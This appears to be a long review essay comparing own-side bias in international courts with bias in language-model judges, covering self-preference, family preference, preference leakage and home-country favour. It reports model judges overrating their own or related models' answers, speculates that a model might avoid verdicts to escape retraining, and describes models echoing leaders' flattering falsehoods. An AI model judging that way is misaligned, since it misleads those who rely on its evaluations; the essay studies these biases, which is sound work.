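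A judge who depends on states for reappointment does not necessarily favour the home state. Larsson, Squatrito and colleagues (2022), in *Selection and Appointment in International Adjudication*, reviewed the rules of 24 international courts, 16 of which expressly allow reappointment. They argue that where each state in effect controls one seat, a judge who wants another term has to satisfy that state. Where a majority of states elects the judges, as in The Hague, the judge has to satisfy a broad coalition, and loyalty to the home state in an unpopular case might lose the judge votes. Where appointments need consensus, any government can punish a judge. The United States has used that rule since 2016 to block appointments and reappointments to the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which can no longer function.

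### Votes against a losing government

The European Court of Human Rights is a good place to separate the four sources because the respondent state's own judge always sits and the court publishes dissents. In *The Impartiality of International Judges*, Voeten (2008) found that when the court ruled against a government, 16 per cent of national judges dissented, compared with 8 per cent of judges from other states. Among ad hoc judges the figure was 33 per cent.

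A national judge was twice as likely as a colleague to side with a losing government, but still joined the ruling against it 84 per cent of the time. Part of the difference may be expertise. Larsson and colleagues point out that national judges help the court to understand domestic law, particularly when the relevant documents are in a language that few other judges read. The judge who knows the domestic law best may sometimes be right that the government complied with the convention. But expertise is a poor explanation for why ad hoc judges dissented twice as often as the permanent judges they replaced, since they had no more of it. They may have sat in harder cases.

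A dissent doesn't change the result. To find out whether partiality ever decided a case, Voeten looked for judgments in which the national judge could have cast the deciding vote. There were 32, and the national judge sided with the government in 24 of them. Voeten estimates that partiality changed about eight outcomes. This matches a simple calculation. The other judges had divided evenly, so an impartial judge might have sided with the government in about 16 cases, eight fewer than the national judges did. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since 32 tosses of a fair coin give 24 or more heads only about once in 286 attempts. Eight outcomes is still a small number, because the court had issued thousands of judgments by then.

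Voeten also found that national judges were reluctant to dissent alone, which is hard to explain if partiality comes from dependence on governments. A judge who mainly wanted to please the government would have good reason to dissent alone, because doing so shows loyalty in public without changing the outcome. The reluctance suggests that judges also care about their standing with colleagues, or that they treat agreement among the other judges as evidence that the government was wrong. Ma and Guo's figures show similar restraint in The Hague, where a state's own judge voted against it only when no other judge supported it. Dissents are therefore an imperfect measure of partiality, because some judges who favoured their governments must have chosen not to dissent.

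### Culture and policy

Voeten found no evidence that judges in Strasbourg systematically favoured states with a similar culture or the same allies, as would be expected if they identified with countries beyond their own. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own governments. The strongest pattern was in policy preferences. Judges differed in how far they were willing to defer to governments, whichever government was before them.

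In an earlier article, *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, Voeten used dissents to place the judges on a scale, as Dyevre later did with divided votes in The Hague. The main division was between activist judges, who read the convention broadly and find violations readily, and restrained judges, who leave more to the states. Neither differences in legal culture nor the human rights record of a judge's country explained the judge's position on this scale. A restrained judge tends to side with every government, so dissents for the home state are a sign of own-side partiality only if the judge dissents more often for that state than for others.

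Voeten found that judges from former socialist countries were more likely than other judges to find violations by their own governments and by other former socialist governments, which is hard to reconcile with a simple theory of national loyalty. He took this as a sign that they wanted to put right a particular set of injustices. If they held these governments to a stricter standard than others, they were partial, though against their own side. But they may instead have recognised violations that western colleagues missed, because they knew from experience how such governments behave. The comparison test cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

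Policy preferences also divide judges whose work has little to do with human rights, such as those of the General Court of the European Union, which hears disputes about competition and state aid. LSE's *Does ideology influence decision making by EU judges?* (2021) summarises a study in which experts rated how strongly each of the court's judges favoured regulation. Former civil servants scored high, and judges who had come from private practice scored low. Scores also varied with characteristics of the appointing state, such as how easy it was to do business there, and a panel's rulings were related to the score of its median judge. The experts may have based their ratings partly on past rulings, so the relation between ratings and rulings is weaker evidence that preferences influence decisions. The link with previous careers does not have this problem, because the judges worked in ministries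 or law firms before they made the rulings.

Governments can use these links when they choose judges. According to Larsson and colleagues, some governments that thought the court in Strasbourg too activist began to appoint more restrained judges, while others went on choosing activists. But a state can only propose three candidates, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) elects one of them by majority vote. Before June 2010, however, a state whose national judge could not sit could, according to PACE, appoint almost anyone it liked as an ad hoc judge. This makes selection a natural explanation for the high rate of dissent among ad hoc judges, who were also unelected and had no fixed term to protect them.

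### What happened when reappointment ended

To separate the effect of judges' dependence on governments from the effect of how governments select them, a researcher needs a change in incentives that leaves the judges the same. A 2010 reform at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg was such a change. It replaced renewable six-year terms with a single nine-year term, and it applied immediately to judges already on the bench. Those judges had the same nationality, training and convictions as before, and the same governments had chosen them, but they could no longer be reappointed.

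Stiansen's *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* compares how judges on the court voted before and after they learned that they could not be reappointed. Afterward, they were significantly less likely to side with the states that had nominated them. Larsson and colleagues cite Stiansen's 2022 version for the same conclusion. This is the best evidence that judges' dependence on their states causes some of their partiality toward those states, because neither selection nor identification can explain a change within the same group of judges.

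According to the European Court of Human Rights, the reform also introduced new judicial formations for the simplest cases and a requirement that an applicant had suffered a "significant disadvantage". Both changes altered the mix of cases that reached a full bench, but this should affect all the judges in a case, not just the one whose state is the respondent. Judges also remained partly dependent on governments after the reform. Stiansen notes that governments can reward loyal judges with other prestigious offices, and most judges need a job when their nine years are over. The fall in partiality therefore measures only the effect of reappointment, and the full effect of career concerns may be larger.

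Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, studied the same reform through judges' separate opinions, in which a judge explains a dissent or adds reasons to the majority's. After the reform, judges wrote more of these opinions. More of the opinions criticised the judge's appointing state, and fewer defended it. Judges with non-renewable terms were also more likely to treat a violation as a systemic problem and to advise their appointing states on how to carry out a judgment. Opinions contain more information than votes, since two judges may vote alike for opposite reasons. But newly appointed judges may account for some of the change in opinions, which would then reflect selection as well as freedom from pressure. Criticism of the appointing state is also better evidence of independence than of impartiality, because a judge can be unfairly hard on that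 state.

Secret voting can also make judges less dependent on their governments, because governments cannot punish judges for votes they cannot see. The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes a single judgment without dissents, and its judges serve renewable six-year terms. *Are Judges on Per Curiam Courts Ideological?* (Cheruvu, 2024) examined 5,434 legal issues that the court decided between 1960 and 1994. Because individual votes are secret, Cheruvu looked at the *rapporteur*, the judge who drafts the judgment, and at the written briefs that governments file in other parties' cases. When the rapporteur's own government filed a brief for the plaintiff, the court was 20.5 percentage points more likely to rule for the plaintiff. With a full set of controls, the difference was 7.4 points.

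Cheruvu then used changes of government to test whether judges side with their governments to win reappointment or because governments choose judges who share their views. A judge who wants another term should follow the new government, whereas a judge chosen for sharing the old government's views has no reason to. In the simplest comparison, the link between briefs and rulings weakened after a different party took power, and Cheruvu concludes that judges were following their own ideology. The evidence for this is thin, because with controls for case features the weakening was no longer statistically significant, and the estimates before and after a change of government were nearly the same. Judges who wanted reappointment would produce that result. So would judges who cared about national interests that governments of every party share, a possibility Cheruvu acknowledges.

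Governments seem to assess judges even when their votes are secret. *Shaping the Bench*, a study of every potential reappointment to the same court, reports that governments considered both a judge's ideology and the judge's influence on the case law. Most judges kept their seats because governments also wanted people whom colleagues trusted with important positions. The study therefore challenges the view that renewable terms weaken independence. Its finding is compatible with Stiansen's if the threat of replacement is weak in Luxembourg and was stronger in Strasbourg. This may be the case because influence within the court helps a judge in Luxembourg to stay, whereas in Strasbourg a government could see how its own judge had voted in every judgment against it.

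Evidence from the WTO also suggests that an adjudicator's visibility affects bias. The WTO's Appellate Body assigned members to cases at random, so nobody could choose a judge for a particular dispute. Pauwelyn and Pelc (2025), in *Are WTO rulings biased?*, studied 25 years of its work and found no general bias towards members' own countries. They did find bias among members who chaired a case, and dissents were significantly more likely when a compatriot of one of the parties sat on the case. They infer that pressure has more effect on adjudicators who stand out from the group. Arias also used panel composition as a natural experiment and did find national bias, but the United States accounted for it. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because a bias confined to one large country can disappear in an average across all countries.

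### Arbitrators and the side that appoints them

Ad hoc judges resemble the party-appointed arbitrators in international arbitration, where each party normally appoints one arbitrator and a third presides. Larsson and colleagues report that party-appointed arbitrators wrote 94 per cent of the dissents in investment disputes, which usually set a foreign company against the government of the country where it invested. Because party appointees hold two of the three seats, they would write two thirds of the dissents even if every member were equally likely to disagree. A better indication of partiality is that they never dissented against the interest of the party that had appointed them.

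Even that record cannot show whether the appointment made the arbitrators partial or whether the parties had picked people who already agreed with them. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, separated the two explanations with an experiment. They gave arbitration professionals a short description of an invented dispute and told them, at random, either that one of the parties had appointed them or that the appointment was blind, meaning they did not know who had chosen them. The participants then said how the parties should share the costs of the arbitration. Because the groups were assigned at random, any difference between them had to come from knowing who had made the appointment.

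Puig's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (Wolters Kluwer) reports that, among 266 participants, those with a party appointment were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay. Puig and Strezhnev call this an *affiliation effect*, a predisposition to favour the appointing party that the arbitrator may not be aware of. It resembles identification, except that the attachment is to a client of only a few minutes rather than to a country. Dependence may also contribute. Nobody in the experiment could earn another appointment, but people who make their living from appointments may have got into the habit of pleasing whoever appoints them.

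The experiment comes close to a swap test for human judges, since the case stays the same while the judge's relation to the parties changes. But arbitrators have wide discretion over costs, and they might show less favour on liability, where they must justify the answer in law. The participants also didn't have to convince two colleagues. *Reconceptualizing the party-appointed arbitrator and the meaning of impartiality* (2023) calls most of the empirical claims about biased arbitrators deeply flawed in substance and method. That criticism applies more strongly to counts of dissents, which don't separate the effect of selection from other influences, than to an experiment that assigned the appointments at random.

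### Why The Hague and Strasbourg differ

Judges favour their own states in both courts, but far more so in The Hague. The two studies are hard to compare directly, because Voeten looked at cases that governments lost, while Posner and de Figueiredo looked at all cases. Posner and de Figueiredo's figures for three large states allow a rough comparison. The United States, Britain and France won 27 proceedings in The Hague and failed to win 20, and their judges voted for them 41 times. Even if the judges supported their states in all 27 wins, they must also have done so in at least 14 of the other 20, or 70 per cent. In Strasbourg, national judges supported their states in 16 per cent of the cases those states lost.

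Selection explains part of the difference. In Posner and de Figueiredo's draft, ad hoc judges cast almost two thirds of the votes by parties' own judges, and a state chooses an ad hoc judge when it already knows the dispute and its own arguments. A government that nominates candidates for Strasbourg does not know which complaints will arise during the next nine years, so it can choose only for general outlook. But selection cannot explain all of the difference, because the permanent judges in The Hague were almost as loyal as the ad hoc ones. Before 2010, governments could also choose ad hoc judges in Strasbourg as freely as states could in The Hague, yet those judges dissented in only a third of the cases their governments lost.

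Judges' dependence on their governments explains even less of their partiality, and the relationship may be the opposite of what one would expect. Before 2010, judges in Strasbourg had shorter terms than judges in The Hague and relied more directly on their own governments for reappointment, yet they were less partial.

The cases themselves probably account for much of the rest. Disputes in The Hague tend to concern borders, armed force or natural resources, and a judge may feel that the country itself is on trial. Most complaints in Strasbourg are brought by residents against their own government, over matters such as a slow court or a bad prison, and a patriotic judge can easily side with the resident. Strasbourg's cases are also more often clear. Only 8 per cent of judges from other states dissent when a government loses, which suggests that the typical case leaves little room for partiality,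 whereas the judges in The Hague were closely divided in many cases. Strasbourg's judges also hold a narrower range of opinion, because they come from one continent and apply one convention, and they argue mainly about how strictly to apply it. Dyevre found that judges in The Hague divide over the West, a subject on which their home governments also disagree.

No study has measured how much each of these differences contributes, and Voeten's figures come from before the court's tenure reform. If Stiansen is right, the gap between the two courts has probably grown since.

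### Which sources a model judge can have

A language model has no salary, term of office or next job, so it cannot depend on an appointer in the ordinary way. A similar dependence could arise if a model foresaw that certain verdicts would lead its developer to retrain it, and avoided them for that reason. But training can make a model partial without this foresight. When a developer rewards some outputs over others, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded outputs more frequent, and the tendency remains after the rewards stop. A promise never to retrain the model would therefore leave its learned tendencies unchanged, whereas ending reappointment in Strasbourg changed the votes of judges already on the bench.

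The people who build the model do have careers, customers and governments to consider. If they adjust the model to suit an important client they depend on, the adjustment affects its verdicts, and the parties being judged may never learn of it.

Of these sources of partiality, selection has the closest parallel in language models, and it happens in two stages. The developer trains and tests many versions of a model and releases the one it prefers. Whoever runs a benchmark or a dispute service then chooses among the released models. A company that picks the model judge for its own product is in the same position as a state that picks an ad hoc judge, except that the company can also run every candidate on the actual case first and keep the one that rules in its favour. A version of Cheruvu's test applies to models too. If new owners take over a developer and change its policies, the versions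 already in use should keep the old leanings, and only retrained versions should adopt the new ones.

A model may behave as if it identified with a country or a familiar style of writing, even though it has no nationality. This tendency could come from the text it learned from or from *post-training*, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. Post-training can also shift a model's national lean. A swap test measures only the verdicts, so its result doesn't depend on whether the tendency amounts to attachment in any human sense.

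Developers can give a model policy preferences without meaning to. A model whose training rewarded sympathy for people in difficulty may favour tenants over landlords, and one whose training rewarded caution may favour whoever wants to leave things as they are. A government appoints judges with policy preferences one at a time, alongside judges whom other governments chose, whereas a developer's preference is present in every copy of its model, including all the copies an operator might put on the same panel.

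These sources of partiality are easier to separate in a model than in a person. Researchers studying the Strasbourg court had to wait for a reform to learn how reappointment affected its judges. With a model, a developer can run the same cases before and after post-training to see which leanings that stage added. An outside experimenter can repeat Puig and Strezhnev's study by telling one copy of a model that the applicant chose it, another that the respondent did, and a third nothing.

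## Do model judges favour their own outputs and their own model family?

A model judge shows *self-preference* if it favours its own answers over equally good answers by unrelated models, and *family preference* if it does the same for answers by other models in its family. Both are forms of own-side partiality. A judge can vote for its own answer without being partial, because a strong model often writes the better answer.

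The two are easy to confuse, as an invented example shows. Three models, Strong, Middle and Weak, answer the same questions, and each judges every pair of answers. Suppose that if human experts judged instead, Strong's answers would win 70 per cent of their comparisons, Middle's 50 per cent and Weak's 30 per cent.

| Judge | Wins for Strong | Wins for Middle | Wins for Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | 50% | 30% |
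| Middle | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Weak | 65% | 45% | 40% |

Strong's verdicts match the experts' exactly. Yet it gives its own answers a win rate of 70 per cent and its rivals' an average of 40, and a reader who sees that 30-point gap across the row may suspect bias. Weak gives itself 40 per cent and its rivals 55, so it appears not to favour itself, although it is the only one of the three judges that does. Reading down a column works better because only the judge changes. Weak's answers win 40 per cent of the time when Weak is the judge and 30 per cent with either of the others, a lift of 10 points. Strong's lift is 2.5 points rather than zero because some of the extra wins Weak gave itself came at Strong's expense.

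Early research often compared a judge's scores for its own outputs with its scores for other models' outputs. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) did this with summaries. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own answer. This controls for the answer's quality, but a judge that is lenient with every model would still appear to favour itself.

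Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, addressed both problems with a regression that predicted each judge's score from the score trained human raters gave the same answer and the judge's general strictness. They added one term for the judge's own answers and another for answers from other models in its family. Across 5,364 answers from nine models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges overrated those from other models in their families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and the smallest Llama model underrated its own answers. The effects were small, but a bias of about 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1 was as large as the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

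### Comparing judges on the same answers

Researchers can measure family preference without expensive human ratings by having judges from every family grade answers from every family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so the study measures only family preference.

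An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the verdict flipped with the order. The average support that judge family *j* gives candidate family *c* is then

P(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + γ(*j*, *c*)

where *b*(*c*) is the strength of the candidate's answers in the view of the whole panel and γ(*j*, *c*) is any extra support from that particular judge. The common statistic takes a judge's support for its own family *f* and subtracts its average support for the other three. This works out as 4/3 × (*b*(*f*) + γ(*f*, *f*)), so it counts ability as favouritism. The corrected estimator holds the candidate family fixed. It takes the support a family receives from its own judge and subtracts the average support that the same family receives from the other three judges. The strength term cancels, leaving 4/3 × γ(*f*, *f*). This is the comparison test, with model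 families in place of states.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Corrected lift, in points | Common statistic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | about 6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | about 6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The common statistic correlated at 0.95 with the families' ability. It made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi impartial, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The corrected lifts are positive for all four families and average 6.7 points.

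Even the corrected lifts compare each judge with other judges that favour their own families. This favouritism takes support away from the family under study, as Weak did to Strong in the example. If every judge takes that support evenly from its three rivals, the effect adds between 1.5 and 2 points to each lift, and Llama's lean is then closer to one point than to three.

A judge might also prefer its own family's answers because they have real merits that other judges miss. Awuni and colleagues tested this on pairs where two human annotators had agreed on the winner, and controlling for the human verdict left the family effect almost unchanged. But the judges matched the human consensus on only 57 per cent of items, when always guessing the most common label would have matched 42 per cent. They also reversed 55 per cent of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. A reversed verdict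 counts as a tie, so any favouritism in it disappears from the average. The lift was 21 points among the stable verdicts, but that isn't a corrected estimate, because some judges contributed far more stable verdicts than others.

The choice of judges also affected who won. Awuni and colleagues used a panel with one judge from each family as their reference. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5 per cent of pairwise outcomes differed from the reference. A panel of Qwen judges alone differed on 22.1 per cent, and a panel of Gemma judges alone on 58.3 per cent. Favouritism cannot explain all of these differences. Awuni and colleagues estimate that Gemma chose whichever answer came first about 88 per cent of the time, and replacing any unstable judge with another would change some close results.

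### Measurements on frontier models

The model families in that study date from 2024. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight much newer models on 620 questions that practising American doctors had submitted to a medical platform. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight anonymous answers. Self-preference is the average rank the other seven judges gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the published win rates and differences.

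| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Difference | Comparisons in which it put its own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
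| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Win rate alone is a misleading measure of this bias. It makes Claude Opus 5 look the most biased, though the other judges also ranked its answers best, and it makes the two Qwen models look unbiased, though both overrated their own weak answers. The difference in ranks can also understate bias, because an answer that others rank second can rise only one place. Opus could therefore hardly have scored above 0.97, even if it was strongly biased. GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer case, because it ranked its own answers near the top while the other judges ranked them in the middle. However, physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so Sol's rankings may sometimes have been right.

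Raw scores would have given a different result again. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but it was even stricter with other models' answers and still ranked its own above almost all of them.

Stronger evidence comes from tasks in which a program can check the verdict. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the known results. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass failing code that it had written itself as failing code from an unrelated model. Such errors were uncommon, since 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct. A strong programmer's mistakes are also harder to spot, which could raise the ratio even if the judge were impartial. When the researchers grouped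 the code by how hard it was to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the groups and to zero in the easiest. On simple formatting instructions, its ratio was 1.5, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1, the ratio expected without self-preference.

Pombal and colleagues also show that a judge can favour itself without favouring its family. On a medical benchmark, they compared each judge's scores with a majority verdict from five models and subtracted the judge's general leniency. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 but underrated gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, by 1.5. The smallest Gemma model overrated itself by 10.9 points and the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8. Ansari and colleagues found a family effect of 1.27 places, but that average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so we cannot tell from it whether a judge also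 favours other models in its family.

Some models favour other models' answers over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equal. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned most strongly against its own answers. It consistently chose its own answer in 19 per cent of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42 per cent for a given answer when both came from other models. That baseline corrects for inconsistent judging, but not for a judge's general preferences. A judge that favours long answers but writes short ones would appear to be biased against its own work, even if authorship had no effect on its choices.

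In another tournament, reported in *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), self-ratings ranged from 38 per cent below the other judges' ratings (GPT-4o) to 90 per cent above them (the small model GLM-4-Flash). But GPT-4o overrated itself in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also inconsistent, since in tests by Pombal and colleagues it was more lenient with its own failing code than with other models'. Whether a model favours or underrates its own outputs therefore seems to depend on the task and the method of measurement as well as on the model.

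### Favouritism or ordinary error

A judge that cannot solve a problem may accept a wrong answer because it cannot tell that the answer is wrong. If the judge wrote that answer itself, the mistake looks like self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with a control. They took cases in which the judge had written the worse of two answers and measured how likely it was to vote for that answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again.

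Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference. The remaining 10.4 per cent was unevenly spread. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62 per cent, 19 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers. On news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. If some of the control answers came from models in the judge's own family, subtracting the control would also have removed family preference, so the remainder may understate the judges' total preference for themselves and their family. The judges were also older models than those Ansari and colleagues tested.

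This result affects how to read the family lifts in *Who Judges Matters*. A Qwen judge may share a misconception with other Qwen models and accept it from any model. Qwen models would express it most often, so they would benefit most. By the definition used for human judges, this judge is inaccurate rather than partial, though a rival model still loses the comparison.

### Why a judge might favour its relatives

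One proposed explanation is that judges recognise their own answers and prefer them for that reason. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more, and Pombal and colleagues found a similar correlation. But knowing the author does not seem to drive the preference. When Ansari and colleagues put the authors' names on the answers, self-preference fell by about 8 per cent. Most of the effect was present when the names were hidden, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text.

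Model judges may favour answers from their own family because that text is more predictable to them. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, which is a word or part of a word, and text in a familiar style gets higher probabilities. Awuni and colleagues recorded these probabilities for the first 400 characters of each answer. A typical token had a probability of about 50 per cent when the answer came from the judge's own family and about 25 per cent when it came from another. Adding this difference to their regression reduced the family coefficient by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116.

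The researchers do not conclude that predictability causes 61 per cent of family preference. Their regression is non-linear, and in such models a coefficient can change when a new variable is added, even if that variable explains none of the effect. Shared training could also make an answer both more predictable and more appealing, without one causing the other. A judge may also find good answers predictable because they are good. A proper test would vary an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related more to recognition and length than to predictability, so the two studies disagree on how much predictability matters.

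Training data is a third explanation. Developers often train one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that a judge can favour its own student, the effect named in the title. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of the same student model on each set of answers. Two students then competed, with both of their teachers as judges. To calculate the leakage score, the researchers took a teacher's win rate for its own student, subtracted the average of the two teachers' rates for that student, and divided the result by that average. If each teacher gave its own student 60 per cent of the wins and the other teacher gave that student 40, the score would be 20 per cent.

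Students of GPT-4o and Gemini produced average scores of 24 to 28 per cent, but students of GPT-4o and Llama produced scores near zero. As with any comparison test, a score near zero may mean that both judges are impartial or that they have the same preferences. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training data, from 23.6 per cent when the judge had written the data itself to 8.9 per cent when a closely related model had, and 2.8 per cent when the judge was an older model from the same company.

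Li and colleagues also tested whether judges could recognise their own students' answers. The judges did no better than chance, while a small program trained to tell three students apart was right 82 per cent of the time. The students had therefore picked up detectable habits, and the judges favoured their own students' answers without being able to identify them. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. This is better causal evidence than the 61 per cent reduction because the researchers changed the text itself, although rewriting may also have altered its quality.

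### How this compares with voting for one's own state

In The Hague, a party's own judge is about 40 percentage points more likely to support it than the other judges are. By the same kind of comparison, model judges favour their own family by only 3.4 to 8.4 points. Unstable verdicts lower these figures, but even among stable verdicts the gap is 21 points, about half that in The Hague. The cases also differ, because settlement leaves the court with mostly hard disputes, while a benchmark contains many pairs in which one answer is plainly better and a slight bias doesn't change the verdict.

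Family preference is closer to a national judge's vote than self-preference is, because the model judge shares a background with the model it grades but did not produce the work itself. A model that grades its own answers is more like a judge who once argued the same case as counsel and therefore has to stand aside.

Model judges differ most from judges in The Hague in what they know about the parties. A judge in The Hague knows which state is which, so a French judge can favour France however its arguments are written. Most of the model judges in these experiments saw no names and favoured text that resembled their own. Rewriting an answer can therefore weaken a model's preference for it, but rewriting a state's pleadings would not weaken a judge's preference for their own country. Some models also consistently mark down their own answers, and there is no sign of a comparable group of judges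 in The Hague who disfavour their own states.

A small bias can still matter more in a model judge, because one model may judge every comparison in a benchmark. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 percentage points between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking based on a model judge's verdicts. In their study, the average family lift was 6.7 points. The two figures measure different things, but a bias of that size could easily reorder models so close together.

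## Do model judges favour their maker's country or bloc?

Model judges that favour answers from their own model family respond mostly to style, since they seldom see who wrote an answer. In a dispute between states, however, the parties' names are part of the case, and a model may lean towards one of them before it reads the arguments. The *home favour* hypothesis is that each model leans towards its developer's country, much as judges in The Hague lean towards their own states. The rival hypothesis is that models lean the same way wherever they come from, because they learned from much the same text and their developers trained them in similar ways.

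A mixed panel would vote differently under each hypothesis. Suppose an American, a Chinese and a French model vote independently on a dispute between the United States and China in which an impartial judge would vote for each side half the time. With home favour, the American model might vote for the United States 70 per cent of the time, the Chinese model 30 per cent and the French model 50 per cent. The United States would then win a majority half the time. But if all three models vote for the United States 70 per cent of the time, it wins 78 per cent of the time, because voting cannot cancel a lean that every member has. The comparison test would show a 40-point gap between the American and Chinese models on the first panel and no gap on the second, even though the second is less fair.

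Both hypotheses can also be true of the same model. Its lean towards country *c* can be written as

lean(*j*, *c*) = *s*(*c*) + *h*(*j*, *c*)

where *s*(*c*) is the lean that all models share and *h*(*j*, *c*) is whatever model *j* adds to it. A Chinese model could therefore favour China more than its competitors do and still favour the United States over China.

Researchers have mostly tested models on ratings of countries, leaders, texts and policies. Rating a text or a policy differs from deciding a legal dispute because no legal rule limits the answer, no opposing party replies, and who supports a policy may be a legitimate reason to trust or distrust it.

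### Evidence of home favour

The clearest case that models favour their maker's country comes from ratings of press freedom. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) gave six models the questionnaire behind the World Press Freedom Index. The models were GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 from the United States, DeepSeek and Qwen 2.5 from China, Mistral Large from France and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates. Each model answered 117 questions about each of 180 countries. The researchers turned the answers into scores out of 100 and compared them with the scores Reporters Without Borders compiled from its experts.

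All six models were harsher than the experts, by between 6 and 17 points on average. Home favour is how much better a model treated its maker's country than its general harshness would predict. It was 11.5 points for DeepSeek, 9.5 for Gemini, 9.2 for Qwen, 8.1 for GPT-4 and 1.9 for Falcon. Loaiza and colleagues count Mistral as the one exception. They report its result inconsistently, but neither version shows a clear home favour. In the text, they give a lean of 2.3 points towards France, significant only at the 10 per cent level, while in a caption they describe the lean as negative.

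A model can favour its home country in this sense and still rate it below the experts' score. DeepSeek, however, rated China nearly 20 points above the experts' score.

All six models were harshest on the countries with the freest press. The regression for home favour corrects for a model's average harshness but not for this pattern, so any model might seem lenient towards a country with an unfree press, such as China. But Gemini and Falcon were harsher on China than expected, so the pattern cannot fully explain why DeepSeek and Qwen were not.

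Ratings of political leaders give a more mixed result. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on four policy areas. All four models rated Macron, Biden and Zelenskyy favourably, and Putin and Trump unfavourably. All except DeepSeek also rated Xi Jinping unfavourably. DeepSeek rated him above the neutral score of 3 on the economy, international relations and the environment, and slightly below it on human rights.

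DeepSeek rated Xi and Putin significantly higher than the other models did, as we would expect if models favoured their maker's country and bloc. But it consistently rated Macron above Xi, and it scored Taiwan and Japan highest of the places it rated. In the formula, its *h* for China was positive but too small to outweigh *s*. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

Some of DeepSeek's favour towards China may come from rules about what it can say. Chang and colleagues examined the intermediate text that DeepSeek wrote before one answer about Xi and found a reminder to avoid commentary on his domestic policies. DeepSeek then declared resolute support for his leadership in the answer. A rule like this could affect answers on a few sensitive subjects but not on a border dispute between two other countries.

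Favour towards a leader can also affect how a model treats evidence. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to regard a leader, then asked whether they agreed with false statements about that person. The more favourable the assigned attitude, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods. A model judge that favoured a party might similarly accept that party's weak evidence too easily, although in this experiment the researchers assigned the attitude.

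### Before and after post-training

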